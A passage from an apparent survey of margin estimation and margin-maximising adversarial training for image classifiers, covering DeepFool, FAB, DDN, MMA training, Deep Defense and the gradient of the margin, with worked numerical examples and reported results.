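A ReLU network is linear within small regions of input space, so the formula is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as x. Otherwise it can underestimate or overestimate the distance. Suppose a one-dimensional input is at 0 with a single rival class, and let t be the distance moved to the right. If the score gap is 3 − 4t + t², the nearest boundary is at t = 1, but the linearised distance is 3/4. If the gap is 2 − t − t², the nearest boundary is also at t = 1, but the linearised distance is 2.

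### When the runner-up is not the nearest class

The class with the second-highest score, the runner-up, is the easiest target to identify, but its boundary need not be the nearest, which can mislead a search. For example, suppose a linear classifier has three classes and the input x = (0, 0) belongs to class 1. At this input, the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 4 and 3, and their weight vectors are (3, 4), (1, 4) and (0, 0).

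For class 2, the runner-up, the gap is 1 and the difference between the weight vectors is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the boundary is at a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. For class 3, the gap is 2 and the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest perturbation therefore has length 0.4 and points in the direction opposite to (3, 4), which gives (−0.24, −0.32). It changes the gap for class 3 by 3(−0.24) + 4(−0.32) = −2, which makes the logits of class 3 and the predicted class equal.

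| Point | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (−0.24, −0.32) | 3 | 2.48 | 3 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

At (−0.24, −0.32) the correct class ties with class 3, and the original runner-up ranks last. A search aimed at the runner-up ends at (−0.5, 0) and overestimates the margin by a quarter. This second point is also on the true boundary, and no boundary point near it is closer to x, so a search that checks only the points around it cannot detect the mistake.

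### DeepFool and FAB

The linear calculation becomes more accurate as the search approaches the boundary, so it makes sense to repeat it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that does this. At each step, the attack computes the scores and gradients of all classes at the current point, finds the class whose linearised boundary is nearest, and moves straight to that boundary. The target class can therefore change from one step to the next. The search stops when the network gives a wrong answer. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% in the original experiments to make sure it crosses the boundary.

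DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop. An earlier attack based on numerical optimisation took more than 50 seconds and found perturbations of about the same length. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, therefore run DeepFool inside the training loop. They report that it takes one to three steps on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three to six on ImageNet. If the network misclassifies an image, they use the true class as the target, because training should then bring the boundary with that class closer.

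Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and need not find the shortest perturbation. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps together may be longer than necessary. In the one-dimensional example with gap 2 − t − t², the first step goes to t = 2, where the network is already wrong, so DeepFool stops there, at twice the true margin.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrected this with an attack known as FAB, which later became the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack. Each iteration has four steps:

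1. Linearise the network at the current point and choose the class with the smallest linearised distance.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that class's linearised boundary, keeping all pixel values in their legal range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, or slightly beyond it. The second projection draws the search towards the original image, but its weight is at most 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the linearisation may be inaccurate so far from the current point.
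4. If the network gets the new point wrong, record the point if it is the closest so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continue from there.

After the last iteration, FAB takes three interpolation steps along the line from the best point to the original image. It can also restart from random points nearby.

In the one-dimensional example, FAB continues where DeepFool stopped. It goes back from 2 to 1.8, linearises again and lands at 1.14, then goes back to 1.03 and lands within 0.001 of the boundary (ignoring the slight overshoot in step 3). On real networks, Croce and Hein compared the attacks using six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five l2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, robust accuracy was 91.4 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack.

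Large logits can stall PGD but do not stall FAB, because FAB works with linearised distances. On one CIFAR-10 network at an l∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 0.3% under FAB.

FAB's disadvantage in training is that it is slow. Each iteration takes two forward passes, which compute the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the classes. With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on Croce and Hein's hardware. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 training images would take almost 17 hours.

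### DDN and AN-PGD

Other searches follow the gradient of a loss instead of computing a distance to each class. The attack by Carlini and Wagner, which Lyu and Li used to estimate margins, minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant C times a term that rewards misclassification. The perturbation fails if C is too small and is longer than necessary if C is too large. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images. The attack therefore has to search for C separately for each image, and it often needs thousands of iterations.

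Their own attack, DDN, removes the constant by treating the direction and the length of the perturbation separately. It starts with a perturbation of zero and a target length of 1, and in each iteration it

- computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, rescales it to a fixed step length and adds it to the perturbation;
- multiplies the target length by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the network, or by 1 + γ if it does not;
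- rescales the perturbation to the target length and clips the pixel values to their legal range.

Once the perturbation's direction has settled, the perturbed input alternates between the two sides of the boundary as the perturbation's length increases and decreases. One increase and one decrease together multiply the length by 1 − γ², so with γ = 0.05, for example, each pair of steps shortens it by 0.25%. The search returns the shortest perturbation that worked.

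DDN needs no target class, because the cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class by its predicted probability. In the three-class example, the predicted probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first step points along (−0.90, −0.43), between the directions to the two rivals, and a perturbation in that direction enters class 3 at a length of 0.45. Later steps can improve the direction. Rony and colleagues obtained results comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with as few as 100 iterations. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

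Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, a defence by Ding and colleagues, uses a simpler search called AN-PGD. It first runs ordinary PGD at an initial radius, with 40 steps on MNIST or 10 on CIFAR-10. If the resulting perturbation fools the network, the boundary must lie between the image and the perturbed image. Otherwise, the search extends further in the same direction, up to a fixed maximum length. In either case, AN-PGD halves the interval ten times to locate the crossing. From the second epoch on, the initial radius for each image is the margin found in the previous epoch.

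Ten bisections locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the interval, but they do not improve the direction. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may find a crossing other than the first. The direction depends on the loss. Suppose PGD starts at x in the three-class example and increases the highest rival score minus the correct score. Only the runner-up affects this loss at first, so PGD moves towards (−1, 0). For any radius below 1 it never leaves that line, and bisection then gives a margin of 0.5. A random start could lead PGD to class 3 instead. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a smoothed loss that depends on every rival's score and whose gradient has the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient.

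Ding and colleagues note that DDN could replace AN-PGD in their method, and they use 1,000-step DDN to measure margins after each epoch. The choice of attack depends largely on computing time. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between speed and distortion. An iterative attack can always find better perturbations given more time, but adversarial training needs fast attacks. The paper's boundary projection attack reaches the boundary quickly, then moves along it to shorten the perturbation.

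### What the target rules cost

The searches use four rules to choose the target class. The number of gradients each rule needs accounts for most of the difference in computing time, since comparing the scores takes almost no time.

| Target rule | Gradients needed | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up by logit | One per step | FAB with a fixed target and no restarts | Misses a nearer class with a lower score |
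| Nearest by linearised distance | One per class at every step | DeepFool, standard FAB | Depends on an accurate linearisation |
| Every class in turn | One per step, in a separate search for each class | FAB with a fixed target and restarts | Cost grows with the number of classes |
| No fixed target | One per step | DDN, AN-PGD | The direction can settle on a class that is not the nearest |

Choosing the nearest class by linearised distance is practical for an evaluation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and computing their gradients takes a lot of time and memory. Croce and Hein therefore added a version of FAB that fixes the target class in advance. It needs only the gradient of one score difference per step, however many classes there are. The first run targets the class with the second-highest score, and each restart targets the next class by score. Any wrong answer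 counts as a success, even if it isn't the target class.

This version was meant to save computation, but it also found shorter perturbations. When Croce and Hein used it in AutoAttack with the ten highest-scoring classes, it almost always gave lower robust accuracy than standard FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST, standard FAB was almost always better. A plausible reason for the result on the other three datasets is that standard FAB makes its first choices of target far from the boundary, where the linearised distances are least reliable. A separate search for each class does not use these distances to choose the target.

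So many searches usually take too much computation to run during training. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared defences that train on estimated margins. One of these originally calculated the linearised distance to every class, but Brooks and colleagues calculated it only for the highest-scoring wrong class, which reduced the computation significantly. Their version makes the error in the three-class example whenever another class is nearer.

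### The soft boundary

A defence can also avoid choosing a class by merging all the rivals into one. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, do this in Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which gives more weight to inputs with small margins. They found FAB reliable enough to study how the boundary moves during training, but too expensive to use in the defence itself. DyART replaces the highest rival score in the logit margin with a smooth approximation called a log-sum-exp:

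φ_β(x) = f_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ exp(β f_k(x)), where the sum runs over all k ≠ y.

The soft boundary is the set of points where φ_β = 0. Since φ_β is a single smooth function, the search can treat the problem as having two classes and needs one gradient per step. The ordinary logit margin is also a single function, but the only rival in its gradient is the current runner-up, so linearising it amounts to the runner-up rule. The gradient of φ_β includes every rival and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

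If M is the highest rival score and there are K classes, the sum lies between exp(βM) and (K − 1)exp(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives a value between M and M + log(K − 1)/β. The soft logit margin is therefore never larger than the ordinary one, and is smaller by at most log(K − 1)/β. For ten classes, this bound is 2.2 logits at β = 1, the value in Ding and colleagues' smoothed loss, and 0.44 at β = 5.

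The network therefore correctly classifies every point on the correct side of the soft boundary. The distance to that boundary, the soft margin, is a lower bound on the true margin. In the three-class example, where the true margin is 0.4, the soft margin is about 0.25 at β = 1 and 0.397 at β = 5. A small β can place a correctly classified input on the wrong side of the soft boundary. For example, if the correct class scores 2 and nine rivals each score 0, φ_β is −0.2 at β = 1 but 1.56 at β = 5.

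Unlike the true margin, the soft margin depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten has the same effect on the soft boundary as multiplying β by ten, which moves it closer to the true boundary. A network can therefore increase its soft margins without moving the true boundary, although never beyond the true margins.

The lower bound also holds only for the exact soft margin. If a search finds a point on the soft boundary that is not the nearest one, its distance overestimates the soft margin and may be smaller or larger than the true margin.

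### What overestimated margins do to training

Like any attack, a search that returns a successful perturbation gives only an upper bound on the margin, and more computation can lower that bound. In Croce and Hein's l2 tests, increasing FAB's restarts from 10 to 100 reduced the average robust accuracy from 36.4% to 35.6%.

Overestimating the margin during training can lead the defence to move the wrong part of the boundary. If the search returns (−0.5, 0) in the three-class example, even doubling the distance to the boundary with class 2 leaves the margin at 0.4 if the boundary with class 3 does not move. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from an input, and note that it remains valid at a boundary point that is only locally the closest. There, it gives the speed of that part of the boundary, which may differ from the speed at which the margin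 changes.

Overestimating a margin can also make the defence skip a vulnerable input. MMA training, for example, only tries to enlarge margins below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.45 and an input's true margin is 0.4, MMA training would push the boundary away from the input, but not if the search estimated the margin as 0.5.

Training on perturbations that are much too long can make a network less robust and less accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned networks for five epochs on perturbed images. DeepFool's perturbations raised one CIFAR-10 network's average margin, as measured by DeepFool, by about 40%, but doubling or tripling their length made a fine-tuned network less robust. The researchers suggest that long perturbations can change what an image shows, for instance by turning a 1 into a 7, while the training label stays the same. When they used a one-step attack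 with much longer perturbations, the CIFAR-10 network's error on clean test images rose from 11.5% to 21.2%, compared with 11.2% after fine-tuning with DeepFool. These tests exaggerate the problem for a defence that stops at the boundary, because they push images well beyond it.

The search can also become less accurate during training, because the network changes in response to it. When Ding and colleagues trained only on boundary points and misclassified images, the loss became very flat around the training images, and PGD became less effective at finding short perturbations. They therefore added the loss on the clean images, with a weight of one third. This lowered the loss at those images and made it rise more steeply towards the boundary, which gave PGD a clearer direction.

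## Can an estimated distance serve as a training loss?

The linearised distance d_k is an explicit formula in the network's scores and their gradients, so ordinary software can differentiate it with respect to the weights. A defence can therefore include d_k in the loss and use gradient descent to increase d_k, without training on perturbed images.

In *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, Matyasko and Chau (2017) proposed an early objective of this kind that generalises the SVM objective. They argued that training a network on added adversarial examples does not account for attackers who change method. Their objective, they showed, is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem for the network, much as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had shown for SVMs. They reported better robustness and less overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

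### A hinge on the linearised distance

Elsayed and colleagues introduced a loss in 2018 that applies the SVM's hinge to the linearised distance. For an input x with correct class y, each wrong class k incurs the penalty

max(0, γ − d_k(x)), where d_k is, as before, the score gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

The constant γ is the minimum distance that the trainer wants between each input and the boundary. The penalty is zero if the estimated distance to the boundary with class k is at least γ, and it grows linearly as that distance falls below γ. If class k outscores the correct class, d_k is negative and the penalty exceeds γ, so the formula also pushes misclassified inputs towards the correct side.

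The loss for one input is either the sum of these penalties over all wrong classes or their maximum. In the earlier three-class example, the linearised distances were 0.5 for class 2 and 0.4 for class 3. With γ = 0.6, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.2. The sum penalises both distances from the start, while the maximum penalises only the class 3 distance until it exceeds the class 2 distance.

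Differentiating d_k in full takes a lot of computation because its denominator contains derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, which training would have to differentiate again with respect to the weights. Elsayed and colleagues avoid these second derivatives by treating the denominator as a constant during backpropagation, though they recompute its value at every step. A training step on ImageNet then takes about 1.6 times as much computation as one with the cross-entropy loss.

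The distance-based loss was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the network's loss, and iterative FGSM repeats this in smaller steps. Under attack, the largest gains over conventionally trained networks were 21% for MNIST, 14% for CIFAR-10 and 11% for ImageNet. The distance-based loss also did better than conventional losses when training data were scarce or some labels were wrong.

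These attacks are weak by today's standards. FGSM tries a single point per image, and iterative FGSM is close to PGD without random restarts, so both can easily miss a perturbation that exists. Both also limit the perturbation's l∞ norm, so they give little information about l2 margins. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues compared this simple loss with DyART, which builds on it.

### What a constant denominator leaves out

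Holding the denominator constant changes what the network learns as well as how much computation training takes. The updates then push towards a larger score gap without accounting for the steeper scores that may come with it. This does little harm to a linear classifier, because part of each update only lengthens w, which does not move the boundary, and the rest turns w in the right direction.

With two or more layers, the update can move the boundary the wrong way. Suppose a two-class network has the score a·x₁ + u·v·x₂, with weights a = 1, u = 0.2 and v = 10, and the input (1, 0.1) has label +1. The score is 1.2 and its gradient with respect to the input is (1, 2), which has length 2.24, so the boundary is 1.2/2.24 = 0.54 away. This estimate is exact because the score is linear in x.

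If the denominator is held constant, only the derivatives of the score matter, and these are 1 for a, 1 for u and 0.02 for v. A step along them might raise a and u by 0.1 each and v by 0.002. The score rises to 1.40, but the gradient becomes (1.1, 3.0), with length 3.20, so the distance falls to 0.44. A step along the full derivative would have lowered u, because raising u mainly makes the score steeper in a direction that contributes little to the input's score.

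This invented case shows that an exact estimate is not enough if the defence differentiates only half of it. It doesn't show how often real training goes wrong in this way.

### Training through DeepFool

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, differentiate the whole estimate, and they improve the estimate by using several linear steps instead of one. Their measure of distance is the length of the DeepFool perturbation. For a two-class network f, each DeepFool step is

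r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

evaluated at the current point. The gradient ∇f is itself a function of the weights. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, for instance, it is the first weight matrix times the output weights of those units that are switched on. Yan and colleagues compute it with a "reverse" network that shares the original's weights and runs through its layers backwards. The forward and reverse networks together produce one step, the perturbed image goes into the next copy, and the chain ends in the total perturbation Δ. Backpropagation through this chain gives the derivative of ‖Δ‖ with respect to every weight, except at isolated points where a ReLU unit switches.

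The training objective is

total classification loss + λ Σ exp(−c‖Δ_i‖/‖x_i‖) + λ Σ exp(c′‖Δ_i‖/‖x_i‖),

where the first sum runs over correctly classified training images and the second over misclassified ones. The constants λ, c and c′ are positive. The first sum falls as perturbations get longer. The second, for which DeepFool aims at the true class, falls as they get shorter.

The exponential gives the most weight to the images that take the smallest perturbations to misclassify. With c = 25, the value used in most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, an image whose perturbation has a tenth of the image's norm gets about 12 times the weight of one whose perturbation has a fifth. Yan and colleagues found that a linear penalty let a few very robust images dominate, which hurt accuracy.

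They fine-tuned existing networks and compared them at the FGSM strength that fooled the defended network on half of the test images. At that strength, an undefended fully connected MNIST network classified only 3.3% of the images correctly, and one fine-tuned on DeepFool images classified 22.6% correctly. On CIFAR-10, the undefended networks classified 23.9% and 33.6% correctly. Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, including on ImageNet. The average DeepFool perturbation of a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet grew from 0.69 to 1.03.

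The competing method in that comparison was not a strong one, because it used a fixed set of adversarial images, made once before fine-tuning, instead of attacks on the current network. Wu and Yu later included Deep Defense in their own comparison.

Yan and colleagues developed the method further in their 2019 paper, aiming mainly for clean accuracy. They dropped the division by ‖x‖ and replaced the reverse network with automatic differentiation. They also penalised a correctly classified image only if its DeepFool perturbation was the shortest for its class in the current batch and among the shortest 20% of the whole batch. The regulariser and weight decay together reduce to the hard-margin SVM when the classifier is linear, the data are separable, the penalty is linear instead of exponential, and the whole training set is used as one batch.

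| Data and network | Clean test error, before → after | Margin by DeepFool, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.79% → 0.90% | 0.76 → 1.90 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87% → 0.56% | 1.07 → 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 14.93% → 13.87% | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% → 5.75% | 0.16 → 0.32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% → 23.54% | 0.82 → 1.74 |

The estimated margins grew by large factors but stayed small in absolute terms. The six CIFAR-10 networks ended with margins between 0.18 and 0.32, below the usual l2 budget of 0.5, and the three ImageNet networks ended between 1.33 and 1.92, below the usual 3. A defence with margins like these would probably rank low on a leaderboard, although this one was not designed for that purpose.

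Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of the second derivatives by treating the gradient ∇f as a constant. The fully connected MNIST network then had a clean error of 1.46%, compared with 0.90% with the full derivative. Their own implementation of Elsayed and colleagues' loss, which takes a single linear step, had an even higher error. These results agree with the argument about the denominator, but they only measure accuracy on clean images, and Yan and colleagues had an interest in their own method outperforming the loss they reimplemented.

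With full differentiation, an epoch takes 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training and needs two to four times the memory, so Yan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an existing network for large problems. Batch normalisation is also a problem because it rescales each image's features by statistics of the whole batch, which makes one image's perturbation depend on the other images. Yan and colleagues had to freeze these layers or replace them with group normalisation, which treats each image separately.

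### Margins at hidden layers

Elsayed and colleagues' loss can also act on hidden layers. If h is the output of some layer, the linearised distance at that layer is the same score gap divided by the length of the gradient with respect to h:

(f_y − f_k) / ‖∇_h f_y − ∇_h f_k‖_q.

The trainer adds up the hinge penalties for several layers, each with its own γ.

A hidden-layer distance has the weakness already described for SVM features. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases that produce h by ten and dividing the weights applied to h by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the distance at h ten times as large. A hinge loss on that distance can therefore fall to zero without any change in the input-space margin.

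Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, define a margin that covers all the layers together. Write the network as a chain of layers f₁, f₂, …, and add a disturbance δ_i after each one:

h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖, starting from h₀ = x.

The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(Σ‖δ_i‖²) for which the disturbed network misclassifies x. Each δ_i is multiplied by ‖h_{i−1}‖ to balance the sizes of the disturbances at different layers.

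Their main theorem concerns accuracy on new, unperturbed data. With high probability, every network that makes no training errors has a test error of at most the order of

(Σ C_i / √n) × √(average of 1/m² over the training set),

up to logarithmic factors and a small extra term. Here n is the number of training examples and C_i measures the complexity of layer i, which grows with the size of its weights. The average of 1/m² depends mostly on the smallest margins: an example with m = 0.1 contributes a hundred times as much as one with m = 1. If someone doubles all the weights of a ReLU network without biases, m and the complexities double together, so the bound gives no credit for mere scaling.

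With this definition, Wei and Ma can add the complexities of the layers, because replacing one layer with a similar one changes m by no more than the difference between the two layers. Earlier bounds based on the logit margin multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants, and that product can grow exponentially with depth.

A second theorem bounds the robust test error in the same way, but replaces the quantities measured at each training image with their worst values over all the perturbations the attacker may use. It applies only to networks that already classify every permitted perturbation of every training image correctly. A large margin in this sense therefore helps robustness carry over from training images to new ones, but the theorem does not provide a way to make a network robust on the training images.

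Nor does the all-layer margin measure the input-space margin directly, though it gives a lower bound. Suppose an input perturbation of length r succeeds. It changes the first layer's output by at most Lip(f₁)·r, and a disturbance δ₁ can reproduce that change, so m is at most Lip(f₁)·r/‖x‖. Hence

input-space margin ≥ m‖x‖ / Lip(f₁).

The converse does not hold, because a small disturbance to a hidden layer may change the network's prediction even if no small change to the image could produce that disturbance. In that case, m is small although the input-space margin is large.

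Wei and Ma's training method based on this idea takes one gradient step to disturb all the chosen layers, then lowers the loss of the disturbed network. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a wide residual network's clean validation error from 3.82% to 3.00%. Combined with PGD adversarial training at an l∞ budget of 8/255, it reduced robust validation error from 45.5% to 42.4%, measured with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. Because the second result comes from adding the method to adversarial training, it does not show that hidden-layer disturbances could replace input perturbations. It also does not cover l2 attacks.

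### When the linear estimate is accurate

The linearised distance is reliable if the gradient of the score gap changes little between the input and the boundary. One can make this exact for a smooth network. Let G be the l2 length of the gradient at x, and suppose the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. If d is the linearised distance to some class, the quantity

κ = Hd / G

is the largest fraction by which the slope can change over that distance. A second-order Taylor bound then places the true distance to that class's boundary between

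d(√(1 + 2κ) − 1)/κ and d(1 − √(1 − 2κ))/κ,

where the upper limit holds only if κ is at most 1/2. For κ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 6% of the truth. For κ = 0.5, the true distance could be anywhere from 0.83d to 2d. For larger κ there is no upper limit. The two one-dimensional examples given with the linearised distance reach these limits exactly: one has κ = 0.375 and a true distance of 4/3 of the estimate, the other κ = 4 and a true distance of half the estimate.

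Wei and Ma make the same point about their own margin. They give a simple lower bound on it using a first-order argument, but they call the argument non-rigorous and add terms that control how fast the layers' derivatives change. Their version requires smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps from one linear region to the next, so H has no finite value, but the estimate's accuracy still depends on how much the gradient changes between the input and the boundary.

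An estimate can also become less accurate as training increases the margin. If d doubles while the slope and the curvature stay the same, κ doubles too. DeepFool reduces this problem by linearising again at each step. It needs up to six steps on ImageNet, which suggests that a single step is often not enough there.

### Raising the estimate without moving the boundary

A network can increase the linearised distance simply by becoming flat near the training inputs. Take a one-dimensional input at 0 with the score gap

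1 − st − (1 − s)t²,

where s lies between 0 and 1. The nearest boundary is at t = 1 whatever s is, but the linearised distance is 1/s. Lowering s from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimate from 1 to 10 and leaves the margin at 1.

DeepFool does not correct this error if the input is allowed to move that far. As in the earlier example, it stops after its first step, and here it returns 10. A defence that differentiates the full estimate directly rewards a lower s. Holding the denominator constant removes that particular reward but introduces the mistake described earlier. A hinge or exponential penalty at least limits the incentive, because it fades once the estimate is large.

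This kind of flattening is a form of gradient masking, and measuring the margins with a different attack can reveal it. In a supplement to *Deep Defense*, Yan and colleagues report average perturbation lengths under both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

| Data and network | DeepFool, before → after | Carlini and Wagner, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.81 → 1.64 | 0.84 → 1.58 |
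| MNIST, LeNet | 1.48 → 2.05 | 1.40 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.18 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.50 |

The average length of the perturbations found by the second attack grew by at least three quarters as much as DeepFool's in every case. This suggests that the networks had not merely learned to make DeepFool overestimate distances, since the second attack should then have found little improvement. On MNIST, DeepFool's lengths grew somewhat more than the second attack's, as one would expect if a small part of the gain were spurious.

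The check is stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's attack was a weaker test than DeepFool because it found longer perturbations. Accuracy under PGD is consistent with the MNIST figures. At an l∞ budget of 0.1, it rose from 1.2% to 33.2% for the fully connected network and from 26.2% to 64.5% for LeNet. That budget is a third of the one Croce and Hein later used on MNIST. The 2019 paper measures margins only with DeepFool, whose estimated distance its training enlarges, and relies on the earlier results to justify that choice.

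## What changes when a network is trained on its nearest adversarial example?

A defence can search for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, add it to the image, and train the network to classify the result correctly, rather than differentiating an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The code resembles adversarial training with a different choice of perturbation, but the method is mathematically closer to gradient ascent on the margin.

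### A minimum with a moving constraint

Let L(δ, θ) be the highest rival score minus the correct score at x + δ, for a network with weights θ. This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. In this notation, the margin of a correctly classified input is

d(θ) = min ‖δ‖ subject to L(δ, θ) ≥ 0.

To increase d by gradient ascent, the trainer needs the gradient of d with respect to θ. Adversarial training has an easier problem because it searches a fixed ball. Danskin's theorem therefore lets the trainer find the worst perturbation in the ball, hold it constant and differentiate the loss at that point.

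In the margin problem, the weights θ appear only in the constraint. Differentiating the length of the shortest perturbation δ* with respect to θ while holding δ* fixed gives zero, because ‖δ*‖ does not contain θ. Ding and colleagues note that Danskin's theorem does not apply directly when the constraint depends on θ.

### The gradient of the margin

The way round this is to follow δ* as it moves. After a small change Δθ in the weights, the shortest perturbation changes by some Δδ, and it must still end on the boundary, where L = 0. To first order,

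∇_θL · Δθ + ∇_δL · Δδ = 0,

with both gradients evaluated at δ*. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which δ* really does move smoothly in this way.

Under the l2 norm, the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so ∇_δL points in the same direction as δ*. The change in the length of δ* is therefore ∇_δL · Δδ / ‖∇_δL‖. Substituting from the equation above gives Δd = −∇_θL · Δθ / ‖∇_δL‖, or

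∇_θ d = −∇_θL(δ*, θ) / ‖∇_δL(δ*, θ)‖.

Gradient descent on the loss at the nearest adversarial example is gradient ascent on the margin, up to a positive factor of one over the steepness of the loss at the boundary.

Ding and colleagues derive this result using Lagrange multipliers. The formula in their Proposition 2.1 lacks the minus sign, apparently because of a slip in the last line of the proof. The error does not affect their algorithm, which correctly lowers the loss at δ*.

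The proof assumes that δ* is unique, that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives near δ*, and that a certain matrix of derivatives is invertible. ReLU networks and the l∞ norm violate the smoothness assumption. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove only that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at δ*, and that a suitable step in this direction increases the margin.

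Training can also undermine the assumption that the nearest adversarial example is unique. In the earlier three-class example, the boundaries with classes 3 and 2 lay at distances of 0.4 and 0.5. Once training has pushed the boundary with class 3 out to 0.5, the two are equally close, and moving only one of them no longer increases the margin. Training with finite steps may then alternate between them.

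### A one-dimensional check

Suppose an attacker can move a one-dimensional input to the right by δ, and the loss is

L(δ) = wδ − m.

Here m is the logit margin at the original input and w is the steepness of the loss. With w = 2 and m = 1, the loss reaches zero at δ = 0.5, so the margin is 0.5.

The derivative of L with respect to m is −1 and the steepness is 2, so the formula predicts that the margin grows by half of any increase in m. Raising m from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss at 0.5 from 0 to −0.2, and the margin becomes 1.2/2 = 0.6, as predicted. Without the minus sign, the formula would have predicted a fall to 0.4.

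The boundary point also avoids the mistake that a constant denominator caused in the linearised distance. That distance is a score gap divided by a slope, and its full derivative is

∇gap / slope − gap × ∇slope / slope².

Omitting the second term can reverse the direction of an update at the original image, where the gap is large. The term vanishes at the boundary because the gap there is zero.

The two-layer network from the previous section had the score a·x₁ + u·v·x₂, with a = 1, u = 0.2 and v = 10, and a margin of 0.54 at the input (1, 0.1). Raising the score at that input meant raising u, which reduced the margin to 0.44. At the nearest boundary point, (0.76, −0.38), the derivatives of the score are 0.76 for a, −3.8 for u and −0.076 for v. Raising the score there with a step of 0.02 times these values lowers u to 0.124, barely changes a and v, and increases the margin to 0.71.

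### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at distance ε, wherever the boundary is. In the one-dimensional example, if ε is 1, twice the margin, the worst loss within the budget is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. If the weights then change to w = 1.4 and m = 0.6, the loss at ε falls to 0.8. The network has improved by the standard of adversarial training, but its margin has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

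If w and m could change independently, a gradient step computed from this input alone would not have made that change. It would have lowered w and raised m, both of which increase the margin. The harmful update requires w and m to depend on shared weights, as they do in a real network. For example, if a single weight s set w = 2 − 0.6s and m = 1 − 0.4s, gradient descent on the loss at ε = 1 would raise s from 0 and shrink the margin.

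Ding and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Let ρ be the worst logit-margin loss within the budget before an update, and let r(ρ) be the length of the shortest perturbation that raises the loss to ρ. The margin is r(0). If the update brings the worst loss within the budget below ρ, then no perturbation of length ε or less reaches ρ any more, so r(ρ) cannot have decreased. What this implies for the margin depends on the sign of ρ:

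- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and r(ρ) is the margin itself.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is zero or negative. The loss reaches ρ no later than it reaches zero, so r(ρ) is a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is zero or positive and r(ρ) is an upper bound on the margin.

In the example, ρ is 1, and r(1) rises from 1 to 1.14 while the margin falls. This is possible because r(1) is only an upper bound on the margin, so raising it does not prevent the margin from shrinking.

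Raising a lower bound does not guarantee a larger margin either. In the same example, let ε = 0.25, so that the loss at ε is −0.5. Changing the weights to w = 3 and m = 1.3 lowers this loss to −0.55 and raises the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.27, but the margin drops from 0.5 to 0.43. The theorem ensures only that the margin stays above ε.

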